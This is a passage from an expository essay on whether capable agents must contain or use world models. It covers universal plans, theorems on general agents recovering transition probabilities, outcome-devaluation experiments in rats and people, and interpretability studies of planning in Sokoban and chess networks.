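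An agent that tried to look ahead everywhere would therefore sometimes run out of time. This result concerns the worst case, and many particular problems are much easier. In the blocks world, a standard test problem, a robot has to rearrange stacks of labelled blocks. It can always succeed by moving every block to the table and building the new stacks from the bottom up. But Gupta and Nau showed in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992) that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The amount of computation needed to look ahead depends partly on how good the plan has to be.

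Storing responses doesn't avoid the problem either. Bylander notes that his results apply to both deliberative and reactive planners. To fill a table with the right response to every situation, someone or something must first solve the same problems.

### A response for every situation

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed having a planner produce a "universal plan", which assigns an action in advance to every situation a robot might meet. The robot then only has to recognise its situation and take the assigned action. In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. A fixed sequence of actions fails as soon as the baby moves a block, but a universal plan has a response to the new arrangement.

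The lock that clicks has a very short universal plan. If the current dial hasn't clicked, the next step is to turn it one setting further. If it has clicked, the next step is to move to the next dial, or to pull the handle if that was the sixth. This plan works for all one million combinations.

Now suppose the dials don't click, but each lock has a six-digit serial number. If the maker sets each combination by adding 3 to every digit of the serial number, one line of instructions opens every lock. But if the maker chooses the combinations at random, there is no short rule, and the table needs a million entries. With twenty dials, it would need $10^{20}$.

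In 1989 the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that most tables are like the random one. Suppose a robot has $n$ sensors, each of which can be on or off, and has to decide only whether to act. There are $2^n$ situations and so $2^{2^n}$ possible tables. Ginsberg imagined storing a table as an electronic circuit made of simple gates with two inputs each. A gate can be one of 16 types, and each of its inputs can come from any gate or sensor, so there are at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+1}$ circuits with $g$ gates. For every table to have a circuit, we need

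$$16^g(g+n)^{2g+1} \ge 2^{2^n}.$$

$g$ has to be about 31,000 with 20 sensors and about 15 billion with 40, and almost all tables need nearly that many gates. Letting the robot act approximately doesn't help, because this calculation already assumes the simplest possible decision.

Ginsberg also argued that interesting tasks would need large tables. A chess player who sees how to win her opponent's queen can stop calculating there and think again if the opponent does something unexpected, but a universal plan needs a detailed answer to every reply, good or bad. Similarly, someone whose blocks a baby keeps moving will eventually try something new, such as carrying two blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is.

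But Ginsberg thought it practical to plan for likely contingencies, and accepted that approximate tables suit tasks such as walking. He objected to leaving out any way to work out what to do when something unlikely happens.

### Structure in the table

In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), David Chapman replied that the counting argument applies only to arbitrary functions. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision works because real images have a lot of structure, and Chapman expected the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do to have a lot of structure too.

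Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than $9! = 362{,}880$ possible arrangements. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of labelled blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements. The part that chooses its actions has 152 gates.

Blockhead uses visual markers to keep track of a few places in the scene, including the next block to copy. It finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and adds the block to the new stack. It treats all obstructing blocks alike, so it doesn't need to distinguish the vast number of ways they could be arranged. Like Brooks's robots, it has no internal model of its surroundings.

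Ginsberg had anticipated such a reply. He pointed out that a table can always be made small if the sensors do the difficult part, as with a sensor that reports "take action 1 now". Blockhead's visual system does much of the processing, and Chapman admitted that it read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. But the system mostly finds and tracks things, which is useful in many tasks, so this objection doesn't seem to invalidate the example.

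Blockhead's task is also unusually forgiving, because Blockhead can pick up any block it has put down and its plan need not be the shortest. Blockhead is strong evidence that a task with an astronomical number of situations can have a small table, but weaker evidence about how many tasks are like that. Chapman accepted that people need to make and use plans for many tasks.

### Limits on compact tables

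Neither side had shown whether every useful table can be made small. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström proved that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, chooses each action quickly, and reaches the goal from every state where it is reachable, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Complexity theorists widely believe that it does not.

Their construction amounts to a row of switches, each of which a robot can set up or down only once, and a list of requirements such as "switch 1 up, or switch 4 down, or switch 7 up". Deciding whether any setting of the switches meets all the requirements is a famously hard problem. The robot runs out of possible actions after a moderate number of steps, so if it had a small, fast universal plan that succeeded whenever success was possible, we could solve the problem quickly by following the plan and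 seeing whether it succeeded.

This argument depends on the switches staying where the robot puts them. If the robot could reset them one at a time, a short rule could take it through every setting until one worked. Someone with a silent lock can likewise try every combination by repeatedly adding one to the number on the dials. This rule is small, quick to apply and always succeeds eventually, but it may take a million attempts.

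Universal plans are easy to construct if they can be either very large or very slow. A huge table can be arranged so that $n$ yes-or-no questions lead to the right entry. A short program can instead plan from scratch at every step and carry out only the first action, much as model predictive control does. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that the program must find a shortest plan each time. Otherwise, a robot that has to turn on a lamp might start one plan by turning a fan off, then make a new plan that starts by turning it back on. Either plan would work if the robot finished it, but by replanning after every action it could keep switching the fan forever.

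Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, asked a related question about single plans that are very long. Some of them have short descriptions. Let $a_k$ be the action of turning on switch $k$ in the binary counter. The plan that gets the first $k$ switches on is then

$$m_1 = a_1, \qquad m_k = m_{k-1},\; a_k,\; m_{k-1}.$$

Thirty of these definitions describe the whole billion-step plan and let us find its millionth action without writing out the others. But Bäckström and Jonsson also gave problems for which, under standard assumptions, no plan has a short description that lets us quickly find any given step.

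Reversible systems, by contrast, always have at least one plan with a compact description that efficiently produces the steps in order. As with the switches, being able to go back makes it easier to manage with a short rule.

### Where the prediction goes

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described universal plans as stores of earlier answers, which take up memory but save time when the robot has to respond. In the same exchange, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished tables that cover every situation from tables that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. Schoppers and Ginsberg therefore both accepted storing plans but disagreed over how much to store.

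Schoppers's dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), showed how to build universal plans automatically from a description of what each action does. He called the plans "reactive rather than predictive", which is true of the robot when it acts. But the planner, running earlier on a different machine, had to use the action descriptions to predict which responses would lead to the goal.

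A clerk at the lock factory could work out each combination from the drawings and write it on a tag for the customer, much as the installer did the heater's predicting in advance. Storing the answers may increase the total amount of prediction. Tagging a million different locks takes up to 60 million lookups, including those for locks that nobody will ever open, while a customer with the right drawing needs at most 60. But a customer with a tag can open the door immediately.

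If a locksmith later turns one of the discs, the old tag still gives the old combination, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, as the thermostat did. A customer with a corrected drawing can work out the new combination. We also can't tell from a tag whether the clerk used a drawing or found the combination by listening for clicks. A tag, like a tuned PID loop, therefore supports the strict form of the earlier-work reading only if we know that its maker used a model.

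### When mistakes are permanent

The lock example also shows that having a model, getting feedback along the way, and being able to undo mistakes are separate advantages. The clicks reduce the average number of attempts from 500,000 to 33 without giving her any model. But either method is safe only because a wrong try does no harm.

Suppose instead that each wrong try has a 5% chance of jamming the lock for good. With clicks, she can expect 27 wrong tries, since six of the 33 are right. Her chance of making 27 wrong tries without jamming the lock is $0.95^{27}$, or about 25%. (Averaging over runs with fewer or more wrong tries gives 27%.) Without clicks, her chance of opening the door is about 1 in 50,000.

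A perfect drawing removes the danger, but real models contain errors. The last two rows of the table therefore assume that each dial's setting in the drawing has a 90% chance of being right, and that she tries the most likely settings first.

| What she has | Wrong tries on average, if harmless | Chance of opening the door, if wrong tries can jam it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drawing nor clicks | 500,000 | 0.002% |
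| Clicks only | 27 | 27% |
| Perfect drawing | 0 | 100% |
| Imperfect drawing, no clicks | 295 | 65% |
| Imperfect drawing and clicks | 3 | 88% |

The imperfect drawing is much better than clicks alone when mistakes are dangerous. But using the drawing without clicks leads to many more wrong tries, because she can't tell which dial is wrong. Kaelbling (1987) makes a similar point in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* about robots that follow a plan without checking whether their actions have the intended effects. She considers this acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings.

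When mistakes can be permanent, it is also valuable to know in advance that a goal is impossible. Jonsson and Bäckström want a universal plan to report this before the first action, because actions taken towards an impossible goal may prevent the system from reaching another one. Suppose that one of the lock's discs has no notch, so no combination works, but a locksmith could still open the door with a key. Someone with the drawing can see the missing notch at once, but someone relying on clicks has to try all ten settings of that dial to find out, and by then there is a 40% chance that she has jammed the lock.

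A correct tag would protect the person at the door just as well as her own foresight, even if whoever wrote it found the combination by trial on an identical lock. If a thousand people with identical locks listened for clicks, about 730 would jam theirs, but the other 270 could tell the next owner how to open the lock. The risk of a permanent mistake is therefore a weaker reason for foresight when there are many copies of the lock and some can be lost than when there is only one.

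## Theorems about agents that can pursue many goals

A thermostat's rule and a tag with a lock's combination each serve a single goal. The rule doesn't reveal how fast the room warms, and the tag doesn't reveal how the lock works. Since 2024, several theorems have shown that a policy must contain much more information if the agent has to do well at many tasks, or at one task in many environments. These theorems support the information reading and add a measure it lacked of how much information a given range of goals requires.

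### One task in many environments

Suppose an agent closes the shutters whenever the barometer falls. This works until someone pushes the needle down by hand. If the agent hears about the tampering, it should ignore the needle. If it hears that a storm is coming but the barometer is stuck, it should still close the shutters. An agent that gets both cases right behaves as if it knows that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. An agent that had learned only that low readings go with storms would have no basis for treating the cases differently.

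In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent's regret stays low under a large set of changes to its environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. By a world model they mean a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others, so that one can work out what would follow if an outside intervention changed one of them. For optimal agents, the approximation converges to the true model. According to the paper, the result holds for any training method and architecture.

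The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition. The agent's decision affects some variable that measures how well things go. To keep that variable high whatever changes, the agent must take account of the variable's direct causes. But a change can also affect the causes of those causes, so the agent must take account of them too, and so on.

The theorem is close to a formal version of Kenton and colleagues' test, which changes what an action does. The integral controller from the heated-room example isn't a counterexample, because it can't handle a heater that starts to cool the room.

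In the barometer example, closing the shutters has no effect on the weather. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Their environment is a controlled Markov process, with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Earlier states and actions do not affect this probability. They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent always sees the exact state. They also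 assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible changes such as a lock jamming for good.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is met by completing any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes many steps that must each go right, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it can't find an engineer.

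The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P_{\text{best}}(\text{success}).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent must succeed at least half as often as the best policy would.

A world model here is an estimate of all the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ with bounded error. Unlike Conant and Ashby's map, it is a predictive model in the sense defined for the heated room.

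A model of transition probabilities contains less information than a causal model. Suppose the weather and the barometer change together within one time step. The probabilities describe how often each combination occurs, but not which one causes the other. An agent could plan for any goal in that environment without this causal knowledge, and would need it only if someone interfered with the barometer's needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

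### Reading the odds from paired goals

To see how choices can reveal probabilities, suppose an old gas heater is either lit or out. Pressing the igniter when it is out lights it with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. The off switch always puts it out. The heater starts lit, and an observer who doesn't know $p$ gives the agent a composite goal with two alternatives:

- Press the igniter first. Then, in ten attempts to light the heater from cold, it must light at most $k$ times.
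- Press the off switch first. Then, in ten such attempts, it must light more than $k$ times.

The first action has no effect on the ten attempts. It only commits the agent to one alternative, before the agent has seen any results, so feedback can't help.

Suppose $p = 0.7$. The heater then has a 35% chance of lighting at most six times and a 62% chance of lighting at most seven times. As the observer raises $k$ from zero, an optimal agent chooses "more than $k$" up to $k = 6$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 7$. The observer sees the choice change at 7 and estimates $p$ as 7/10. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ can choose the less likely alternative as long as its chance is at least half that of the other. Its choice would first change at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

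The same reasoning works for $N$ attempts. Let $k^*$ be the point where the choice changes. The chance of at most $k^*$ successes and the chance of at least $k^*$ must both be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, or the agent would be failing more often than $\delta$ allows. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, then gives

$$|k^* - Np| \le \sqrt{\frac{Np(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

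Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to press the igniter with the heater out and one for the result. The first action takes another, so $n = 2N+1$. Dividing by $N$ gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate $\hat P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, which means 50 attempts, the error is at most about 0.07 if $\delta = 0$ and 0.10 if $\delta = 0.5$. Even an optimal agent would have to handle goals about 5,000 sub-goals deep to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for the same $P$.

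The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P = 0.001$, then at $n = 101$ the error can be 0.0045, more than four times the probability. These paired goals therefore wouldn't show whether the agent knew that the heater leaks gas once in a thousand presses.

The theorem's assumptions rule out a lock that jams permanently, but the goals still make some mistakes permanent. An agent that has committed to at most three lightings fails if the heater lights a fourth time, even though it can still return the heater to any state. As with the silent lock that might jam, the agent can't safely learn by trial and error.

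### Agents that need only the next step

The bound is undefined at depth 1 because its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about myopic agents, which pursue only goals that must be met in the next state. They showed that one cannot infer any limit on a transition probability from an optimal myopic agent's policy.

If the goal is for the heater to be lit at the next step, such an agent presses the igniter whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.001, because pressing the off switch would be worse. The general proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value of them.

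The myopic policy still contains some information about consequences. It shows that the igniter is at least as likely to light the heater as the off switch is. That is similar to knowing the sign of $k$ in the rubber-band rule, and may be enough for many controllers.

Neither theorem covers depth-1 goals without a deadline, such as eventually reaching a particular state. An agent that moves at random will, with probability 1, eventually reach any state that remains reachable, so it is optimal for every goal of this kind without knowing anything about its environment.

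### A test with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tried to recover a model from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained the agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length.

The experiment used simpler paired goals, which offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the heater at $p = 0.7$, for example, an optimal agent would commit to three lightings in a row (a 34% chance) rather than one failure (30%), but to one failure rather than four lightings in a row (24%). Those two choices show that $p$ is between 0.68 and 0.72.

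Every agent broke the theorem's main assumption, because at every depth it failed some goals completely. The recovery still worked fairly well, with a mean error at depth 50 of 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. At depth 600, the error for the more experienced agents was only slightly lower, at 0.031. This is probably about as accurate as the agents' own knowledge. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically leaves an error of about 0.03.

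But each of these agents built an explicit model from its random walk and planned with it, although the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can extract a model the agent already has, but it provides no evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the exact state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

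If an agent can randomise, its choices are informative about $p$ only if its failure rate $\delta$ is below 0.5, because tossing a fair coin between the two alternatives always gives at least half the best possible chance of success and requires no knowledge of $p$. An agent that can't randomise has to choose one alternative, so its choices are informative even at $\delta = 0.5$.

Cifuentes also proved that goals with only two alternative sequences of results, like those in the experiment, are enough. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$. In the original proof, a pair of goals with 50 attempts covers all $2^{50}$ possible sequences.

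The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that, after the first action, moving at random is as good as any other way of meeting the paired goals, because there is no time limit. The agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it has to judge which alternative is more likely. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking too long might also make it false.

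This explanation makes the original theorem less surprising. Choosing between the paired goals is in effect a bet on a single probability, and an agent that bets well on every transition must know that probability for each one. But the maintenance robot's choice between repairing the machine and finding an engineer has the same form, and nobody designed that choice to test the robot's knowledge. How much the theorem implies about practical agents depends on how many ordinary tasks require comparisons like this. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, but leave identifying them to future work.

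### A model in pieces

The bound seems to allow a very unreliable agent to have a very accurate model, because for any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the error goes to zero as $n$ increases. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this combination is unrealistic. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% as often as the best policy, it completes the task seven times in a row less than half as often, and 44 times in a row less than 1% as often.

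A proof shows that a non-optimal agent's failure rate eventually exceeds any fixed level below 1 as its goals get deeper. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't randomise, that its choices depend only on the present state and the goal, and that it does a task the same way when the task is part of a longer goal. The original theorem still holds at any particular depth $n$, but its users can't assume that the failure rate $\delta$ stays the same as $n$ grows.

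Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, so the world model they recover is a set of separate pieces. Their paired goals set exactly $r$ successes against exactly $r+1$. With ten attempts at lighting the heater and $p = 0.7$, an optimal agent prefers exactly seven successes to six or eight, which puts $p$ between 7/11 and 8/11. For $N$ attempts and $\delta$ below 0.5, the error on a certified transition is at most

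$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

The first term shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but the second doesn't shrink. When $N$ is large, neighbouring numbers of successes are almost equally likely, so a slightly careless agent can choose either one over a wide range of $r$.

The table compares the largest possible errors for 50 attempts and $P = 0.5$. The columns give the original bound, Cifuentes's bound for agents that may randomise, and the bound for certified transitions.

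| Failure rate $\delta$ | Original theorem | Agent may randomise | Certified transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | no bound | no bound |

Certification gives a much better guarantee for very competent agents but a worse one for mediocre agents. The improvement for competent agents comes partly from better constants, because Richens and colleagues had also derived an error of order $1/n$ plus a term of order $\delta/\sqrt n$ for small $\delta$ and large $n$.

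The certificate procedure can decide whether a transition qualifies only if it is given the transition's true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or from tests. It is therefore useful for auditing what an agent knows, but not for learning about an environment that nobody understands.

Checking whether an agent understands its environment seems to require evidence beyond its policy. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same choices would count as good. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't tell an agent that understands the real environment from one that acts sensibly on false beliefs. This is compatible with a result from Richens and colleagues, whose procedure recovers an agent's model if the agent acts almost optimally according to it, whether or not the model is correct.

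Lu and colleagues also tried certification in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. This suggests that an agent can do well with a model that is accurate only in places, if those are the places its tasks depend on. These agents also planned with explicit models, so the experiment doesn't show how other kinds of agent would behave.

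### Whether there is a model-free path

The theorem proved by Richens and colleagues applies to policies of any origin. It implies that if model-free learning ever produces an agent with a low failure rate on enough deep goals, the agent's policy will contain an implicit model. They summarise their result as "No model-free path to general agents", but "model-free" normally describes a way of learning rather than the resulting policy, and the theorem doesn't rule out learning of this kind.

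The slogan holds only as a claim about difficulty. Training an agent that can pursue many goals is at least as hard as learning what actions do in its environment. If the environment is too complicated or unpredictable for that, no training method can guarantee in advance that the agent will succeed at goals that take many steps, and the agent will have to learn as it goes. This matters because part of the appeal of model-free methods was that they seemed to avoid the problem of learning an accurate model.

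The theorem doesn't support the look-ahead reading. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A long enough list of responses would encode such a model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to ask about, and with 50 attempts $k$ can take 51 values. A list of about 100,000 first actions would therefore let an observer estimate every probability, although no entry is a probability and looking one up involves no prediction. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the list's author predicted the right responses or found them by trial.

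Whether such a list "has a world model" depends on the definition. Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that people use the term for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Under a definition that broad, it is unsurprising that capable agents have world models. The 2025 theorem is more informative because it specifies which probabilities an observer can recover and how accurately.

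The theorem doesn't cover a controller with a single goal, because the recovery procedure works by changing the goal and seeing when the agent's choice changes. A thermostat accepts different temperatures, but for each one it only has to pick the setting that moves the room in the right direction, much like a myopic agent. It can also correct itself after seeing the result, while the paired goals force an agent to commit before it sees any results. The difficulty of the goal doesn't matter, so a program that plays superb chess but can only try to win is as far outside the theorem as the thermostat is. A program that could also force a draw, or lose in exactly thirty moves, on request would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

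## Experiments on animals, people and neural networks

The theorem about general agents leaves open whether an agent uses the model that its policy contains. Experimenters can test this by letting a subject learn that an action brings a certain result. They then change the result, or what the subject believes about it, without letting the subject repeat the action. When the subject can next act, they watch what it does before it experiences the new result.

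Suppose a commuter hears on the radio that her station has closed. If she takes the bus that morning, she has connected the news with what would happen if she walked to the station. If she walks there anyway, finds the gates locked and takes the bus the next day, she has learned by trial. An observer who watched only on the second day would see her take the bus in both cases. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents is similar, but timing matters more here because a system that learns by trial also adapts eventually.

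### Rats and spoiled food

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. A second kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did. The experimenters then removed the lever and used lithium chloride to make the rats ill after eating one of the two kinds, until the rats refused to eat that kind. For some rats it was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered food. The rats that now refused the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

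Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. The final test must withhold food, because otherwise a rat could press the lever, receive a pellet it now finds disgusting and learn from that to stop. The other group had been just as ill, so general sickness doesn't explain the difference. A rat that had only stored "press the lever in this box" would have kept pressing. These rats must have connected the lever with a particular food and the food with its current value, which is a prediction, though only one step ahead.

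Practice can remove this sensitivity. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After illness had put these rats off the pellets, those with 100 presses pressed less than their controls, but those with 500 pressed about as much as theirs.

Before the food changed, both groups of rats pressed the lever and got their pellets, so their success didn't show which group was using a prediction. One species can therefore control the same outcome with or without predicting it. The well-practised rats did so without looking ahead, like the thermostat. The less practised rats did use predictions, which is evidence against the view that animals manage with stored responses alone.

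### Habits in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) seemed to find the same effect of practice in people. Their volunteers pressed buttons for chocolates or corn chips and then ate one of the two foods until they were sick of it. They pressed less for that food after one day of training, but not after three.

Other laboratories have found it hard to produce habits through longer training. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that compared shorter with longer training. In all five, longer training failed to make people less sensitive to a change in an action's value.

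This could mean that people keep looking ahead however much they practise, but there are more ordinary explanations. A few days at a keyboard is little practice compared with years of driving the same route to work. Volunteers who see that the experimenter has made one outcome worthless also have an obvious reason to stop and think.

An experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, published in 2019, suggests that people can have habits that stay hidden when they have enough time to respond. People practised pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols for four days, and the experimenters then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. With enough time, people easily pressed the new keys, but when they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old ones. If the suggestion is right, a stored response is ready first and a slower process replaces it when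 there is time. Whether a person looks ahead may therefore depend on how much time they have as well as on the task.

### The two-step task

Outcome devaluation gives only one informative test per subject, because a subject that has experienced the new result can learn from it. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a task that repeats the test hundreds of times (*Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, 2011). A participant first chooses between a left and a right symbol. The left one leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the right one does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, which may pay money. Their chances of paying drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

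The informative trials are those with an unlikely transition. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. If she repeats whatever was rewarded, she'll choose left again. If she uses what she knows about the screens, she'll choose right, because that is the usual way to reach blue. Say she now thinks the best blue option pays 70% of the time and the best pink one 40%. Then

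$$\text{left: } 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.49, \qquad \text{right: } 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.61.$$

The 17 participants, who played 201 trials each, seemed to use both strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as simple reward learning predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been likely. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies, in which a weight of 0 means only repeating rewarded choices and 1 means only using the transition probabilities. The median weight was 0.39.

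Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare disputed this interpretation in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (2020). They gave participants fuller instructions, with a story that explained why the unlikely transitions happened. These participants chose almost entirely as planners would, with little or no sign of simple reward learning. Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated agents that only planned but had a wrong model of the task. For example, an agent might believe that choosing one of the first two symbols lowers the chance of winning on the next screen. The standard analysis classified such agents as mixtures of planning and simple reward learning, and many real participants misunderstood the task.

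The task can also make habit look like planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan pointed out in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that a participant could learn a rule such as "after a win on blue, choose right", and so make the planner's choices without computing anything about the future. Since a planner with a bad model can also appear to act from habit, researchers need to see what happens between the situation and the choice to tell the two apart. That is hard in a person, but in an artificial neural network they can read and alter every internal number.

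### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. Like the planning problems Bylander studied, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

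The player in this case was a neural network that learned from rewards over 250 million steps. It had no explicit model of how boxes move and no built-in search procedure. It keeps a small memory for each square of the grid and updates every memory three times before each move. Earlier work had shown that networks of this kind solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests that they use the extra time to think. Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network. They would say it was planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

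They read the memories with linear probes. Each square has 32 numbers in each of the network's three layers. If $g$ is the list of numbers for one square in one layer, a probe gives each possible answer $k$ the score

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights learned from examples, and the answer with the highest score wins. One set of probes had to say whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction the agent would next push it: up, down, left, right or never. Another set answered a similar question about the agent's own steps. With five answers, a probe has only 160 weights and sees only one square, so it can hardly solve the puzzle by itself. On levels they hadn't seen before, these probes did far better than probes that received the board instead of the network's memory.

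When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive updates, some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, which resembles backward chaining. In some levels, a short path appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the arrows matched its later actions more closely.

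To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then replaced a square's memory $g$ with

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which pushes the network towards the answer $k$. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, made from 25 designs of each type by reflection and rotation. For comparison, the researchers did the same with random weights.

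| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make the agent take the longer route. But the probe weights did much better in every layer, and the agent went on to solve the level by the route that the researchers had written into its memory.

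This is strong evidence that model-free learning can produce a system that looks ahead. It fills a gap left by Richens and colleagues, whose test agents all had explicit models. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a bad route disappears. The agent also passes a limited version of the rat test. When walls appear or vanish during a level, it changes its plan before trying the moves whose results have changed. But it had seen walls in training and can see them on the board. Nothing suggests that it could use the information that boxes can now be pulled.

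### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network processes a position once, in 15 layers, and gives each legal move a probability. It still reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site.

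Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't, so that simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count this as three moves, one for each side's turn. The question is whether the network already represents the rook on h4 when it chooses the knight move.

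The network has a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each square of the board, so the researchers could test this question directly. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position where the winning move no longer works, then copied the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in one of the later layers for the square where the third move lands, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive square unconnected with the puzzle's moves, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

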